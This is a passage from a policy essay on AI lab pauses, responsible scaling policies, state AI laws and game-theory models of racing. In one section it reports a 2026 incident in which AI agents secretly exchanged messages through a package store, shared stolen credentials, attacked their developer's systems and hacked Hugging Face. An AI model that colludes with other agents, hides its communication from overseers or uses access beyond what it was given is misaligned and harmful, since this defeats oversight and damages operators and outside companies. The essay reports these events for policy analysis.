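Christiano had more trouble with the objection that an RSP tests only for threats somebody has thought of. A commenter argued that solving every known problem is not enough for safety, so a lab should have to show that further scaling is safe before it continues. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but said that critics could not "move the burden of proof by fiat" and would have to persuade governments and labs first. He would have voted for a lower threshold than ASL-3, or for stricter protections on any system larger than LLaMA, a model Meta had released that year, but he was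 not the one deciding. This explains why he settled for less, but the tests could still miss unknown dangers. The commenter added that Christiano was one of the most influential people on the subject and should try to change minds before looking for a compromise.

Others wanted him to demand a pause outright, and one feared that the public would hear "responsible scaling" as a promise that it was safe to carry on. Christiano agreed that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs. He did not want it to be the only option, because it would be costly and politically difficult, whereas people who disagreed about the risk could all support a pause that depended on test results. The fear about how the public would hear the term was reasonable, since ARC Evals edited its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to offer RSPs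 as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause.

### What American law took from the policies

The best test of his prediction is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which became law in September 2025. Legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made voluntary safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. This is close to the path Christiano described, in which voluntary practice gives lawmakers both a model and a reason to act.

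The law applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic in 2023 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
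| Threshold | ASL-3, as Anthropic defined it | Each developer defines its own |
| Testing | Every three months and every fourfold growth in effective compute | Each developer describes its own method |
| Security | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights | Each developer describes its own practices |
| Missing protection | Pause training | Whatever the developer's framework says |
| Changes | Board approval after consulting the trust | Publication with reasons within 30 days |
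| Enforcement | Internal reports to the board and the trust | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

A promise to pause can therefore become binding in a limited way. If a lab's framework says it will stop training when its security is inadequate, and it carries on, California's attorney general can sue, but the law doesn't let the state order the lab to halt. The $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a lab can avoid it by rewriting its framework first, as Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

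Legislators had considered stricter proposals, which would have required a "kill switch" for certain AI systems and third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and stopped requiring developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Audits were one of the main things Christiano had found missing in 2023.

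This record supports the critics on one point, since the law lets companies write their own rules and stops cities and counties from adopting new ones on the same risks. But the record does not fit simple regulatory capture. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and legislators weakened it to answer objections. It is impossible to know whether they would have passed something stricter if no lab had published an RSP, but the veto a year earlier suggests that stricter rules faced other obstacles.

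New York has followed California closely. Its RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The governor had complained that the original bill lacked specificity, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York's financial regulator has broad authority to write rules under the act, so the state may eventually require more than California does.

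In December 2025, by contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak national standard could remove even the duty to follow a published framework.

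## What a lab needs before it can stop

A lab can credibly halt only if it can stop without handing its work to someone who will continue it, and if its rivals and the public have reason to believe it would stop. Even a law that forced every lab to keep its promise to pause would not guarantee that the pause did any good. Christiano has argued mostly about the ability to stop, while the companies' changing promises have mostly affected whether anyone believes them.

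### Why security comes first

A lab can stop training its newest model if it finds the model is dangerous, but if a thief has already copied the weights, development continues elsewhere, probably with fewer precautions. A rival with its own chips may not even need the weights, because it can learn a better training method from stolen code or research notes and build a similar model itself.

Christiano told Patel in 2023 that security had to come early. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he added that labs lacked the security and internal controls even to train very powerful models safely. He wrote that if protections did not improve, the only question would be when to pause. He expected security against a determined state to be extremely difficult, but thought a lab with a good plan could still defensibly continue.

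By November 2026 he thought labs had run out of time. He said on Patel's podcast that they should stop improving their algorithms "right now", both for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for reinforcement learning. According to Constantin, his evidence was that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, where they reached Slack or OpenAI's shared code and could have copied most of the work on algorithms. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. A state's intelligence service could very likely do the same.

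Rodriguez reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says security experts at the labs tell him the labs are "probably penetrated by the CCP already". This is second-hand and the experts are anonymous, but Christiano's case doesn't depend on it.

A lab that continues its research while fixing its security might build superintelligence before the fixes are finished. Christiano thought the fixes would take at least several months and possibly 6 to 12, and he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Until the fixes were finished, thieves could also steal each new discovery, while a pause would limit them to what already exists.

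How long the pause would last depends on what must be ready before it ends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Patel describes one that ends when labs can secure their weights and research secrets, which matches Constantin's account. The difference is very large, because engineers can estimate how long securing a company takes, but nobody can say when alignment will be solved.

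Christiano has a good answer to the narrower version of the objection that a pause would let China catch up. He thinks racing with weak security is itself bad for American national security. If American labs later needed to slow down for safety, they would not be free to do so, because an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. This argument is stronger for algorithms than for computing power. A thief who has the weights still needs enough chips to run many copies, so the United States would keep part of its lead after a theft. A pause would also give Chinese labs time to discover for themselves what they might otherwise have had to steal.

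Christiano admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but did not say what anyone there thought. His seat on OpenAI's safety committee may not help much, since the committee's best-known power is over releases and he wants to stop research that happens long before a release.

### Noticing trouble in time

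Even a lab with perfect security has to know when to stop. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to hold back AI development from the ability to track how risky it is. Christiano doubts that labs have either. He told Patel that labs' risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for them to notice "when things are starting to go off the rails" and respond properly.

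OpenAI's trouble with its own agents in 2026 supports Christiano's view, especially of the response. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes what happened. An agent found it could write files to Artifactory, a store for software packages, and left a note there for another agent. Soon the agents were exchanging so many messages that the store broke down. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems, using their message board to share passwords and techniques, and went on to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

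OpenAI's staff had therefore noticed a problem, and they treated it as an ordinary security fault. Mowshowitz concluded from the public timeline that OpenAI then kept training the same model, which had spent months learning that such cooperation worked. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in a rival's failures, called the apparent facts concerning but said he could not confirm them, and urged OpenAI to explain what it had done. If Mowshowitz is right, better tests would not have been enough without someone willing to discard months of training.

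### Stopping alone

In 2023 Christiano was ambivalent about a pause by Western labs alone. He thought that if it didn't cover hardware, its effects on the risk would be "more ambiguous" than those of a global pause that did. He expected catch-up growth from unused chips, and he expected some of the work to move to countries with laxer rules.

His readers criticized this from both sides. One pointed out that AI Impacts, a research group, had found no historical case of a hardware overhang, and that ever larger training runs drive investment in chips. Another thought any slowdown would be pointless without worldwide policing, because China would cheat as states had cheated on nuclear agreements. Someone replied that a misaligned AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, does not benefit the country that builds it, but this would discourage cheating only if Chinese leaders believed in the danger. A more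 practical reply was that countries that control the supply of chips could demand regulation and inspections in exchange for chips.

Christiano's November proposal looks a lot like the pause he had doubts about, since it would stop American labs and leave hardware alone. By his earlier reasoning, chips would pile up for 6 to 12 months and developers would then make up part of the lost time. But the 2026 pause is meant to give labs time to secure their systems, which would stay secure even if catch-up growth erased much of the delay. A lab that had done this could stop again later, when it has a more dangerous model and more reason to stop.

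Christiano thinks labs acting alone still cannot do enough. The coordination he called for in September would have to work among rivals. In his 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected something like a strong world government only in the very long run, after a long period of competing states.

Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, makes a broader case for stopping first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a lab that stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. He argues that stopping alone is simpler than negotiating, because the lab can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who he thought had argued only against a cruder kind of unilateral pause.

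Irving also disputes that labs would find it easier to promise to pause on the condition that others do. To keep such a promise, a company must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have paused, and companies rarely act on such evidence. His own plan has a similar but smaller weakness, because the lab must decide when to conclude that nobody is following and would face heavy commercial pressure to do so early.

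### What became of the promises to pause

The companies have moved towards promises that depend on what other companies do. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training if its protections fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now plans to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

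The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that it might adopt some protections only if other developers adopted similar ones.

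Each company can defend its clause, since pausing alone achieves less if others carry on. The new wording may be more honest than a promise the company would have broken under pressure. But rivals learn little from a promise with so many conditions. Anthropic can decide that it is not in the lead, and OpenAI can point to a less careful competitor, so all three companies could follow their own policies without any of them stopping.

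### When rivals would stop together

The heads of these companies say they would prefer to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew everyone else would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, built a mathematical model to work out why.

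In the model, each of two firms advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

If another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. It wants to stop once the risk exceeds the gain. When two firms see each other's actions immediately, neither goes past this point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see it and stop too. If news of a stop arrives late, they can go past it, and if it arrives very late, both may race until disaster occurs.

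The two economists then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and both have already reached the point where they would rather stop if the other did. The results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- With low trust, both firms always race, and disaster is certain.
- With middling trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
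- With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. The chance that they do falls roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is crazy, so halving those odds cuts it to about a quarter.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why low trust is damaging. Suppose a lab values the future at 100 if both labs stop, 10 if both race until the disaster, and 4 if it stops while its rival races on. If *p* is the chance that the rival will follow, stopping first is worth 100*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is better than racing when *p* is above about 6%. If large profits before the disaster raise the value of racing to 60, *p* has to be above about 58%.

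Better monitoring does not always help. A firm that quickly learns what its rival is doing risks less by stopping first, but it also loses less by waiting to see whether the rival stops. When trust is moderate, modestly better monitoring can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop at once, and only much faster monitoring restores it. Clark concludes that a slowdown would need both shared information and tools to check it, as nuclear arms control did.

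The model leaves out several things that matter to Christiano. It has only two firms, and both know the size of the risk. Neither can steal the other's technology, even after one stops, so the model assumes the security that he says is missing. It also treats stopping as permanent, while he proposes a pause of months.

The same economists removed that last restriction two months later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and resume, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Disaster can strike whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, even during a pause. If racing makes both firms' profits grow at a rate *k*, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the top speed of AI development, then both firms do better by keeping level with safety research than by racing once the effective risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*k*.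 With profits growing at 20% a year and safety research at half speed, the threshold is a 10% risk of disaster per year.

Christiano's estimate of takeover risk over the next year is roughly that size, so on these invented figures restraint would only just be worthwhile. The risk would have to be higher to restrain firms whose profits grew faster. Even above the threshold, there is a range of risk in which each firm may race because it expects the other to. The firms in the model care only about profits, and the economists note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to everyone else. They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

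### Pacing instead of pausing

Amodei has proposed something between racing and stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted labs to slow down enough to make their models safe, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

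His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its training processes and its promises as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

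Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Working with them adds more to its credibility than another written promise would, because outsiders can see whether it keeps its word. But evaluators can only hold Anthropic to what it has promised, and since February it has promised less about pausing.

Other labs have mostly offered approval. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive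 called for everyone to slow down.

Amodei's second essay partly meets this objection because it asks for laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei also noted that the White House had published an accord recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators and had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

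He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If he stopped believing this, he wrote, Anthropic would stop. Christiano's argument about security is a problem for this position, because if thieves can copy a lab's discoveries, a speed limit slows the lab but not the thieves. Pacing therefore needs good security almost as much as pausing does, and Anthropic would need it even more if it later decided to stop.

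Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the plan is too weak for another reason. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

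### The case for waiting

Lifland's point about the American lead also supports an argument against an early pause. If the lead is short, a lab that uses it up now will have none left when its models become truly dangerous. Christiano can answer that the lead is of little use while others can steal it, but the repairs he proposes might take a year and might still not keep out a determined state. In 2023 he called that level of security extremely hard to reach. The United States could therefore lose time to its rivals and still be unable to stop safely.

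Another objection is that the public is not ready for a pause. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, is headed "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If most people think a pause is pointless, it may collapse under commercial pressure and make the next one harder to arrange. Christiano's views lend this objection some weight, as he has argued that governments respond mainly to what AI can already do and that time gained later is worth more.

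But waiting makes sense only if the public gets a clear warning while labs can still stop. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even a 20% chance makes it risky to count on the warning coming in time. A pause to fix security also needs less public support than an indefinite one, because it has a definite end and even people who think AI is safe have reasons to protect it from theft.
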